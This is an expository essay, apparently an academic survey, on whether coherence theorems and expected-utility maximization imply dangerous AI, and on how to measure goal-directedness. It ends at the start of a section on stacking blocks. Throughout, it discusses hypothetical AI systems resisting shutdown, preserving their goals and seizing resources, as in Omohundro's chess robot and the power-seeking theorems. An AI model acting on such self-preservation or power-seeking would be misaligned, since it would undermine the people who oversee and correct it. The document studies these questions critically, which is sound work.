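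Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't require an agent's preferences to fit any of these narrower forms. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed what has to be added to the axioms to require this. They start with preferences between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy the usual four axioms, we can define the reward for a step as the amount the step adds to the utility of the history so far. But the agent or its designer may need to remember the entire past to compute this reward, because it may depend on all of it.

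To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Together, the five axioms hold exactly when some utility function over histories satisfies

u(step t, then history h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. An earlier step can therefore make the rest of the history matter less, or not at all, but it can't reverse which of two continuations is better.

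The person with the diet violates this axiom, because whether they prefer fish or meat at dinner depends on which one they didn't have at lunch. But their preferences over whole days can still satisfy the original four axioms. Calling this person incoherent relies on the fifth axiom, and it is hard to see why a rational eater would have to accept it.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a kind of language. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and gets its meaning from the preferences between policies that the whole reward function represents. On this view, the results above show which preferences one language can express, and a designer who needs to express others can choose a different language.

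### Scoring only the final state

The narrowest set of outcomes contains only the possible states of the world at some final time. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, proved that coherence is not vacuous for these outcomes. Their setting is deterministic, and the agent sees the whole state. Its choice may depend on the state and the time, and there is no reward before the end. They showed that some policies can be optimal only if all final states are equally valuable, and that these are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link every final state to every other.

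Suppose a robot can move from any room to any other at each step but always stays where it is. When it starts in the kitchen, it could end up in the hall but stays, so the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall. When it starts in the hall, it also stays, so the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen. The same goes for every pair of rooms, so they all tie. Staying put therefore can't be the best policy under a function that ranks some final rooms above others, though it can be under one that scores the robot's own behavior, as in the example of the rock.

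The general proof works backward from the end. The value of a state at time t is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it:

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ reachable in one step.

An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value available. Suppose that from one state the policy moves to A when it could have moved to B, and that from another state, at the same time step, it moves to B when it could have moved to A. Then A must be worth at least as much as B and B at least as much as A, so they have the same value. If the agent continues optimally from A, it ends in a final state worth V(A, t), and likewise for B. So those two final states also have the same value.

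If X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, then X ties with Z. If these ties connect all the final states, the policy maximizes only a uniform utility function. Otherwise, we can put the tied states into groups. The policy's other choices rank some groups above others, and this ranking can't contain a cycle, because a cycle would have forced those groups to tie. Numbering the groups from worst to best then gives a non-uniform utility function that the policy maximizes.

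With three rooms and one move left, a policy assigns one of the three rooms as the destination from each starting room, so there are 3³ = 27 policies.

- 3 policies always end in the same room, which can be strictly best.
- 18 end in one of two rooms, which must tie for best.
- 6 end in a different room for each start, so all three rooms must tie.

The theorem excludes only the last six. If we also know that the robot never values two rooms equally, we can exclude 24.

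The theorem depends on the reward being zero at earlier steps. If we can reward moves, we can reward the robot for every move its policy prescribes, by enough to outweigh anything that happens at the end. Each of the 27 policies is then the only best one for some reward function, which makes the result trivial again. The stay-put robot, for example, gets a reward for going "from kitchen to kitchen" and "from hall to hall". Rewarding it only for being in particular rooms along the way wouldn't be enough, because each room would still have to be at least as good for it as all the others.

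Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. We can produce any field we like by placing charges freely, but where there are no charges, a field has to obey restrictive laws. Similarly, they think coherence tells us about behavior far from whatever the agent directly cares about. This still works if there are some rewards along the way, provided there are long stretches without any. They argue that people who fit a utility function to whatever a system does have usually misunderstood coherence, which is about utility over some specified thing. They exempt Shah from this criticism, since Shah knew this and was making a different point.

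The theorem also extends to nearly optimal agents, for which an inconsistent choice shows that two values are close rather than equal. It doesn't extend easily to agents that can't see the whole state, because the proof relies on giving each earlier state a value, which no longer makes sense for them.

Steven Byrnes pointed out another condition in a comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. If the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths lead to the same state, we can rationalize any path by valuing its final state most. Another commenter gave the example of a building with two prize rooms. A visitor goes to room A after entering by the front door and to room B after entering by the side door, although both rooms can be reached from either door. If only the room counts, these choices are coherent only if the visitor values A and B equally. But if the final state includes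 the route, the visitor may prefer walking straight ahead.

Scoring only the end of a history rules out no behavior if the end contains a perfect record of the path. Byrnes doesn't think this matters much in practice, because real records are imperfect. Someone who cares only about what is written in a ledger in 2050 can do whatever they like for 25 years and then alter the ledger. If nobody could alter it, he would say the person really cares about the path.

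### The traveler and the book

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) uses two examples to argue that defining outcomes either narrowly or widely leads to unwelcome verdicts. In one, a traveler goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. If outcomes are histories, the traveler may prefer round trips. If each city instead has a fixed value, and the traveler could have stayed put, the trip makes no sense. San Jose would have to be worth at least $50 more than San Francisco, Berkeley at least $50 more than San Jose, and San Francisco at least $50 more than Berkeley, so San Francisco would have to be worth at least $150 more than itself.

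In the other example, someone wants to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world can show whether the writer has succeeded, because the records of earlier years may be lost or forged. Adding up a fixed score for each year doesn't work either. Suppose the writer regards any gap as complete failure, so that missing two years is no worse than missing one. If missing the first of those years lowers the total by c₁ and missing the second lowers it by c₂, then c₁ + c₂ = c₁, so c₂ must be zero. The same argument applies to every year, so no gap can lower the total.

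Ngo thinks such goals are common. He gives Shah's example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who follow moral rules also care about how results come about. We can avoid calling these people and the traveler incoherent by scoring histories instead of states, but then we can't call anyone incoherent.

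Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had contrasted, though he stood by the post's overall argument. There is also an option between the two definitions. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had given an example of reasonable-looking preferences between walks along a cliff that a simple model with a fixed discount can't represent. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step, which is enough to represent the writer's preferences about the book. Each year with a reader gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, so that later years count in full. Each year without a reader gets a reward of −1 and a discount of 0, so that nothing afterward counts. A thousand unbroken years then score 0 and every other history scores −1, matching the writer's ranking.

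The traveler can't use this freedom if only the cities count. However we discount the future, each leg requires the next city to be worth at least $50 more than the one before. So we seem to have found a set of preferences that includes the writer's and excludes the traveler's.

Unfortunately, it also excludes Grace's tourist, who pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home. Each place would have to be worth more than the other by the price of the ticket. We can make the tourist's choices coherent by adding "has already seen Paris" to the state. But once the state includes where people have been, we can do the same for the traveler.

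### Coarse states and short memories

Ngo raised a further problem for anyone who scores states. The traveler never returns to quite the same state, because by then they are slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and remember the trip. If we count these differences, every choice is between new states, and no series of choices can show an inconsistency. No axiom requires us to ignore such details, though in daily life we do. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think they have changed their mind or are being inconsistent, even though the second ice cream comes with the memory of refusing the first.

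We therefore have to group states before we can test anything. We can do this by asking, as Broome does, which differences could justify a preference, or, as Wei Dai does, which differences any optimizer would notice. The 2024 post *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies* describes an attempt to measure coherence that ran into this problem in CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle vary continuously, so the program almost never reaches exactly the same state twice, and the method stopped working. The suggested fix was to divide the states into a finite number of cells, but the project didn't do this.

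The verdict would then depend on the size of the cells. If they are tiny, almost no two situations fall in the same cell, so there is almost nothing to compare. If they are large enough that a pole leaning slightly left falls in the same cell as one leaning slightly right, a good program looks inconsistent, because it rightly pushes the cart in a different direction in each case. To choose a suitable size, we have to know that the task is to balance the pole and which differences matter for that.

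Ngo concluded that coherence could be a substantial claim only if it were defined relative to the features people consider important and left out goals that extend over time. He thought it would then be better to give up on formal coherence as a predictor and use Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. That seems too pessimistic when somebody has already decided what matters. If a warehouse owner cares only where the boxes are at closing time, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can identify patterns of movement that serve no preference about where the boxes end up, though the owner has to supply the list of outcomes.

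Another possible compromise is to let outcomes extend over time but limit how much of the past they can include. Computer scientists do this with reward machines, devices with a finite number of internal states that change as relevant events happen and help determine the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task with a reward of 1 if the agent has previously collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The machine needs to store only which metal the agent collected. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that, with a similar device, an agent loses nothing by considering only the current state of the world and of the device.

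Most of the examples above need only a little memory. The machine has to store what was for lunch in the diet example, whether there has been a gap in the book example, and whether the tourist has seen Paris. A limit on memory also excludes some strange objectives, such as a reward for following one particular list of a million random twitches, because the machine would have to keep track of its place in the list.

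But it doesn't separate the writer from the traveler. A machine needs to store only the previous city to reward the traveler's circle. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines can express the same objectives as regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. (Goals about an endless future need something stronger, such as temporal logic.) "San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley, repeat" and "someone reads the book, repeat" are both about as simple as regular expressions get.

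So a formal limit on memory or complexity can exclude arbitrary behavior, but not behavior that is simple and pointless. The traveler's loop seems pointless to us because we can't think of a reason to pay for it, while we can easily imagine wanting to write a book that lasts. But a railway enthusiast might pay for exactly this trip, and we couldn't tell from the route whether the traveler was an enthusiast or a confused commuter.

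## Whether danger follows from utility maximization alone

To predict that a utility maximizer will seek power, we need to know something about its utility function. A machine that lets people switch it off and a machine that seizes a power station to keep itself running each maximize some utility function over whole histories. So do a railway enthusiast and a confused commuter who ride the same circular route without harming anyone.

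Shah argues that the expected utility theorem alone does not imply that AI would be dangerous. If it did, it should also imply this in a world without chance, where a machine can foresee exactly what each act leads to. But in that world the axioms reduce to little more than transitivity, and it would be strange if we could derive an AI takeover from transitivity.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The argument people usually cite for the dangerous behavior starts with goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies.

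Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play if it is turned off, so it will try to stop anyone from doing that. More energy, matter and computing time would help it play, so it will try to get them, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts. It will also protect its utility function, because it would play less chess with a different one.

Omohundro introduces expected utility theory halfway through his argument. He uses the theorem to argue that a machine able to improve itself will remove circular preferences and any other inconsistencies that waste its resources. But he has already assumed that the machine has a goal, because he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the acts most likely to accomplish it. As Shah pointed out, the argument goes from having goals to maximizing expected utility,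 and the converse doesn't follow.

Omohundro also gives a utility function that reverses one of his conclusions. If a machine's utility is the total time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, the best thing it can do is overwrite that function. He considers such a machine too obscure for anyone to want to build. He is probably right, but that is a judgment about what people will build.

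### When extra resources help

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the part of the argument about resources into a theorem. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent can collect resources in one region and spend them in another. The agent's utility depends only on the final state of each region. They asked what the agent would do to a region it doesn't care about, which might be where people live.

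Let u be the highest utility the agent can reach without taking anything from that region. The theorem assumes that the agent can collect resources there without any lasting loss and use them to reach a utility higher than u. Every optimal plan therefore takes something from the region.

Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts as 0000, and doesn't care about the neighboring region, which starts as 1010. Using only its own region, the best it can do is burn two bits and flip the other two, for a utility of 2. It therefore burns all four of its neighbor's bits instead, which yields enough energy to flip all four of its own, for a utility of 4.

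An agent that cares about the neighbor's region won't necessarily protect it. If the agent also values 1s there, it will change some of the neighbor's bits to 1 and burn others, leaving at most one 0. Anyone who wanted to keep the pattern 1010 is likely to lose it either way.

The twitching robot doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Dewey's function already gives the robot the highest possible score, so extra resources can't raise its score. The function also scores acts, whereas the theorem's model scores only final states.

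One advantage of this theorem is that it doesn't depend on what most goals are like. If we know a machine's objective and circumstances, we can ask whether more resources would let it score higher. But the model assumes an agent that finds the best plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it can't be used to predict when a machine with limited abilities would start behaving this way. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death only crudely, for example by adding a rule that its actions stop having effects.

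### Counting what random utility functions favor

Another approach is to ask what most utility functions favor. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that, in Markov decision processes, certain symmetries in the environment are enough for optimal policies to tend to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli later summarized the result as showing that when the agent can observe everything, most reward functions have an optimal policy under which the agent keeps its options open and stays alive.

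To see how the counting works, suppose a robot first chooses whether to turn its camera and motors off or leave them on. Its program then sends two commands, each either "left" or "right". If the camera and motors are on, the robot sees itself turn after each command. If they are off, the program still sends the commands, but the robot sees only a blank screen.

The robot has five possible observation histories: one blank history if it is off, and four sequences of turns if it is on. If their utilities are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each history is equally likely to have the highest utility, so staying on is best with probability 4/5.

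Now suppose that utility depends on acts as well as observations. The robot can send four different pairs of commands when it is off and four when it is on. It stays on in four of the eight histories, so staying on is best with probability 1/2.

| What receives a random utility | Histories or results if off | If on | Chance that staying on is best | With ten commands instead of two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
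| Acts and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Observations only | 1 | 4 | 4/5 | 1,024/1,025 |
| Last observation only | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

We don't need to assume that the utilities are independent. Any five different numbers can be assigned to the five observation histories in 120 orders, and staying on is best in 96 of them. Turner's theorems usually take this form. Given any utility function, we rearrange its values among the outcomes and count how many of the rearranged versions favor each act.

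Turner obtained the result for acts and observations separately. He showed that in a deterministic environment, for any two first acts, exactly as many rearranged versions of a utility function strictly favor one as the other. He concluded that optimal behavior for these utility functions tends to look like random twitching. He thought randomness in the environment wouldn't change this in any interesting way, but he didn't work out that case. So the set of outcomes that lets us describe any behavior as utility maximization also removes this statistical reason to expect power-seeking.

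The even split depends on counting commands the robot sends while it is off. If switching off also stops the program, no further commands go into the history. There is one history with the robot off and four with it on, so the probability of staying on is again 4/5, even though acts count. But the robot stays on only because there are more sequences of acts it might happen to like. It has no similar reason to collect resources unless they let it do more things.

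A commenter on Turner's work described a case in which programmers gave a chess program an evaluation function that assigns a random value to each position, and had versions of the program play each other. Versions that looked further ahead consistently won. They tended to make moves that gave their pieces more mobility, because a branch with more possible continuations is more likely to contain the position with the most extreme value. A version that looked only one move ahead wouldn't have this tendency. So an agent can value having options without having a sensible goal, but only if it compares acts by what they lead to.

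### Power when we know nothing about the goal

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes fewer assumptions about the environment. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he is skeptical of the coherence arguments for this. He represents our ignorance of the agent's goals with a random utility function. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change how likely the function is, every small range of utility functions must have a nonzero probability, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. These assumptions allow the utilities of different outcomes to be related, which the calculation for the robot did not.

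Tarsney measures power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can still bring about. If one choice leaves open every lottery that another does, and more, a random agent is more likely to make the first choice. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern. A destroyed agent faces a single lottery, whereas a surviving agent could usually get about the same lottery by doing nothing and could also do other things.

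Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so we want a way to compare any two situations. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose if we assume nothing more about how their goals are distributed. His proof holds for three or more outcomes.

Suppose there are three outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and get an even chance of the other two. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An easy-to-please agent, which gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which gives one outcome 1 and the other two 0, gets 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. To predict which position a random agent will choose, we have to know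 whether such agents are usually easy or hard to please.

The problem largely disappears if the agent might gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than having absolute power. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent must sacrifice too much to get it or already expects to do very well without it. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reason for the same means, is more informative about machines with a real chance of dominating the world. It may be much less informative about machines that exist among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet existence.

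These results also depend on what counts as an outcome. Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough. If an outcome includes the agent's acts, an agent that has seized power can no longer bring about a history in which it never seized power. Histories that begin with different acts are also different outcomes, so one act can never leave open all the lotteries that another does.

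Tarsney leaves preferences about the agent's own acts for later work, but he doubts that they would reverse his conclusions. A machine might have a strong aversion to seeking power, so we could no longer be certain that any agent would seek it. But if we know nothing about its preferences, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, and the usefulness of power might still make the machine more likely to seek it than avoid it. Judging by the example of the robot with the camera, this depends on how much acts matter to the agent. If the robot's utility depends mostly on what it observes, with a small random bonus for each sequence of commands, the chance that staying on is best remains close to 4/5. As the bonus comes to dominate, the chance falls toward 1/2.

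An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. In one of Tarsney's examples, several friends order a pizza, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept any topping anyone suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when the friends want different things and won't give way, and people seem unlikely to give way to a machine that wants their electricity.

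### Gallow's challenge

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks the usual argument is too quick to conclude that a rational agent will try to get whatever would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. We can't assume that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent machine, because a drawback is something the machine doesn't want, and we are supposed to know nothing about what it wants.

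Gallow distinguishes "small worlds", which leave out which choice the agent made, from "grand worlds", which include it. Suppose an agent has, for every possible world, an act that is sure to bring it about, plus one act whose result is uncertain. If the worlds are small, no set of desires can make the uncertain act better than all the others. Similarly, if a drinks machine has a button for each drink, no preference about what is in the cup can make "surprise me" better than every other button. If the worlds are grand, the uncertain act can be best, because the agent might enjoy not knowing what will happen. Gallow uses grand worlds for most of his argument because a real machine might care about what it does. For example, a machine that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to stop calculating in order to dismantle humanity.

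He then assumes that a machine's desires are random in three respects. We expect every world to satisfy them equally well on average. Each world is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount. We can't infer anything about how much the machine likes one world from how much it likes another. Under these assumptions, the machine is equally likely to prefer either act in a single decision between two. If there are n acts, it has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any particular one, so with four acts the chance is at least 12.5%.

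Gallow does find three biases. The first is toward acts that leave less to chance, if we also assume that the machine's desires for each world follow the same bell curve. Suppose two acts have certain results and a third has an even chance of two other results. The third act's expected utility is an average of two random numbers, so it is less likely to be extremely high or low. A machine with random desires chooses each of the certain acts about 35% of the time and the gamble about 30%. This bias doesn't obviously favor gaining power. If anything, it may work against it, because a machine that makes itself smarter may find it harder to predict what it will do next.

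The machine's second bias is toward keeping its current desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to take the first prize. Even if it cares whether its desires change, it can reach two outcomes by keeping them and only one by changing them. If the utilities of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best with probability 2/3. Gallow considers this the most plausible of the usual claims about instrumental convergence, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

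The third bias is toward acts that allow more choices later. We saw this effect when switching off the robot also stopped its program, so it is consistent with Turner's finding of an even split, which applies when every act leaves the same number of histories.

Whether a tendency to keep options open leads a machine to protect itself depends on the situation. Suppose a machine can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, a machine with random preferences is more likely to play, because the safe option leads to no further choices.

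Gallow concludes that these biases give some reason for concern but don't show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligent machine. Even if a machine is more likely to exterminate humanity than to pursue a harmless activity such as gardening, extermination may still not be likely.

Critics of the paper objected that real agents value similar worlds similarly, so learning how much a machine likes one world should tell us about others. This seems right. If a machine likes one world with many paperclips, it will probably like others, and resources for making paperclips will help it reach many of them. Gallow agreed that his distribution was the right thing to question, but asked which distribution the critics would use instead.

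### Slightly wrong utility functions

Shah argues that only some kinds of utility function, when slightly wrong, will lead a powerful machine to cause a catastrophe. A more common view is that any slightly wrong utility function will, so giving a power-seeking machine nearly the right one would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose the right utility function gives 1 to good histories and 0 to the rest, but the designers accidentally give 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst that can result from this small error is that Shah stubs his toe.

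Suppose the designers' function gives every history a score within 0.01 of the right one. The machine's policy can then fall short of the best possible policy by at most 0.02, because the function can overrate the machine's policy by at most 0.01 and underrate the best one by at most 0.01. Small errors in every score would therefore do little harm, but they are not the only concern.

But a function can be right about nearly every history and badly wrong about a few. If the designers give the highest score to one terrible history, a machine that can bring it about will do so, even if every other score is correct. Shah thinks the usual worry makes sense for errors about some high-level concept, such as whether people care about their experiences reflecting reality. A function that counts only how happy people feel might rank ordinary histories sensibly, but it could still give its highest scores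 to histories in which everyone lives in a pleasant illusion.

Shah concludes that we should say a slightly incorrect goal can lead to catastrophe, rather than a slightly incorrect utility function. Functions with mistaken concepts are a small, special subset of the functions that could score histories, but they may be the kind people would write down or a machine would learn.

### Random goals and the goals people want

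To apply results about typical utility functions to real machines, we have to decide what "typical" means. Nobody has shown that training draws goals from any of the distributions in these theorems. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but he thinks it fair to object that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Tarsney likewise says he has given no argument that the goals of real machines will be close to random. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines whether the theorems make an existential threat from AI more likely, and Tarsney reports that Thorstad finds no strong support for that worry.

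The counts could change if simpler utility functions are more likely, as they may be in a machine of limited size. In the discussion of Turner's result, one participant argued that the conclusions would mostly hold even if simpler functions were weighted more heavily, then withdrew the argument as mistaken. The participant still expected something similar to hold in practice, though probably with a weaker effect.

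Turner came to think that his result about histories was correct but practically irrelevant to making AI safe. He objected that the reward in training mainly adjusts the network and isn't the machine's goal, and that real policies aren't optimal. Turner and Tadepalli had tried to avoid the second problem by considering many decision-making procedures, including some that learn from experience and some that are partly random. They found a tendency to seek power whenever a procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it toward different results. Their finding doesn't assume optimality, but we still have to know which settings training will produce.

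These objections weaken the evidence from random goals, but they don't show that trained machines will be safe. If training selects for outcomes, as Yudkowsky's defenders argue, it could make goals that favor power more common than they would be by chance. People want machines to cure diseases, run profitable companies and win wars, and money, computing power and staying in operation would help with all of these. For such objectives we can ask directly, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares do, whether the machine could achieve more with more resources, without having to count utility functions.

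Danger doesn't always follow from utility maximization, even when the goal is an ordinary one that concerns only results. In one of Gallow's examples, a machine's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. A machine whose goal was to make sure nobody in the city ever ran out of milk would have much more use for extra resources.

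## Telling a goal from a fitted utility function

We could predict what Gallow's milk-fetching machine would do because Gallow told us its goal. With a real machine, we often have to infer the goal from behavior. Every policy that picks definite acts maximizes some utility function, so besides finding one that fits, we need a test that some machines would fail.

### Rewards that explain everything

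Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behavior. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a constant reward is always a solution, but a useless one, because it makes every policy optimal. A constant reward fits a mouse that runs toward cheese just as well as a mouse that runs away from it. We can exclude constant rewards by requiring the observed policy to beat all others, but Dewey's function also meets that requirement if rewards may depend on the whole history.

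Mistakes make the problem harder. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann analyzed this difficulty in 2018. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. We observe only the policy, and many pairs produce it:

- a perfect planner, with a reward of 1 for each act the policy prescribes
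- a planner that does as badly as possible, with a reward of −1 for each of those acts
- a planner that ignores the reward and simply follows the policy, with any reward at all

Simplicity alone can't identify the true pair, so to learn what the agent wants we have to assume something about how it plans. Suppose the shortest program that computes the policy is L bits long. Each pair on the list needs that program plus a few extra lines, so it takes only slightly more than L bits. The true pair can't be much shorter than L bits, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so the pair is also a program for the policy. It may well be longer, since it has to separate what the agent wants from the mistakes it makes.

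Experiments can help distinguish a goal from a fitted utility function. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite a result showing that an observer who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal. But the result assumes that the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and they doubt that language models meet these conditions.

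### What a short description rules out

Simplicity is more useful for deciding whether to describe a system in terms of a goal at all. Suppose an agent chooses between two acts after each of 2²⁰ possible histories. Listing its policy takes one bit per history, or 1,048,576 bits. The goal "reach the square with the cheese by the shortest path" takes 424 bits, at eight bits for each of its 53 characters.

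To get a policy from this goal, we also need a planner and a model of the world. We can allow 10,000 bits for all three together. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ descriptions of that length or shorter, and 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ policies, so almost no policy has such a description. If a short goal correctly predicts what an agent does after every history, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

But "always take the first act" is shorter still, and it doesn't mention a goal. We therefore have to compare goals with simple rules as well as with long lists. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and two colleagues treat "agent" and "device" as rival explanations of a system's behavior. A device follows an input-output rule, while an agent pursues a goal and occasionally acts at random. They give simpler goals a higher prior probability, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the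 system is an agent, given what it did.

Suppose the cheese is on the left ten times and the mouse turns left each time. "Turn left" and "get the cheese" predict this equally well. If we move the cheese to the right and the mouse follows it, "turn left" fails, but the rule "turn toward the smell" still works. To distinguish that rule from the goal, we need walls that force the mouse to walk away from the smell before it can reach the cheese. As we add mazes, an input-output rule needs more exceptions, while the description of the goal stays the same length. So we can get strong evidence for a goal only in a varied environment. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau's group tested the method only in small grid worlds.

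### Scoring how well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, we need to know how an agent pursuing U would behave, including an agent that isn't very good at it. For each level of expected utility that is possible in the environment, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Call these the model policies for U. The score of a policy π is then

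MEG(π, U) = the highest value, over all model policies m, of the expected sum of log m(act) − log(1/k),

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, m(act) is the probability that m gave to the act the agent took, and k is the number of acts available.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Each model policy goes toward the cheese with some fixed probability, and the one that uses 0.8 predicts the mouse best. Its average log probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two acts. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores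 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behavior just as well.

If we don't know what the mouse wants, we can score it against every utility function in a class and take the highest score. The result then depends heavily on which class we choose, as we can see by scoring more mice in the same setting.

| Behavior | Utility depends only on getting the cheese | Only on the direction taken | On the cheese's position and the direction |
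| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes toward it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, utility can depend on everything that happens, and every mouse with a definite rule gets the maximum score, as in Dewey's result. MacDermott and colleagues recognize that any measure of goal-directedness has to avoid this. Their method lets researchers leave the agent's acts out of the utility function, and they mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. They warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative, since the text is the model's act. A low score isn't conclusive either, because the agent may be pursuing something that nobody thought to include.

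They also tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid where an agent tries to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region and computed the best policy each time. The score for the true reward fell as the region grew, because an agent is more likely to reach a large region by luck. But the highest score over a broad class of utility functions stayed high. The best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it well. The goal that best predicts an agent can be narrower than the one its designers intended, and we might discover the difference only by blocking the nearest squares.

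Xu and Rivera instead compare two ways of producing a policy. The first is to pick a policy at random. The second is to pick a reward function at random and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They count a policy as goal-directed if the second way is much more likely than the first to produce it.

The robot with three rooms and one move left has 27 policies, so a random pick gives each a probability of 1/27. If we give each final room a random reward and take the best policy, that policy goes to the same room from every starting room. There are three such policies, each with a probability of 1/3, so their goal-directedness is (1/3)/(1/27) = 9. The other 24 policies score 0. If the random rewards depend on both the starting room and the final room, all 27 policies are equally likely to be best and they all score 1. So this measure also depends on which reward functions we allow.

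Exact ratios are hard to compute in larger settings, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate them. They generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four acts, and chose policies at random in half of them and by solving for a reward in the other half. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state, which was less common among policies chosen for a reward.

They also fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on math problems. Some copies learned from every word fragment in a text and others from only one or ten, as a stand-in for frequent and rare rewards. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell these groups apart, even on a different set of math problems. But learning from fewer fragments doesn't necessarily make a model give more weight to distant results, so the classifier may have detected only the difference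 in training.

### Stacking blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid the problem of finding the goal by stating one in the prompt. They then measure how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random acts) / (result with full use of abilities − result of random acts).

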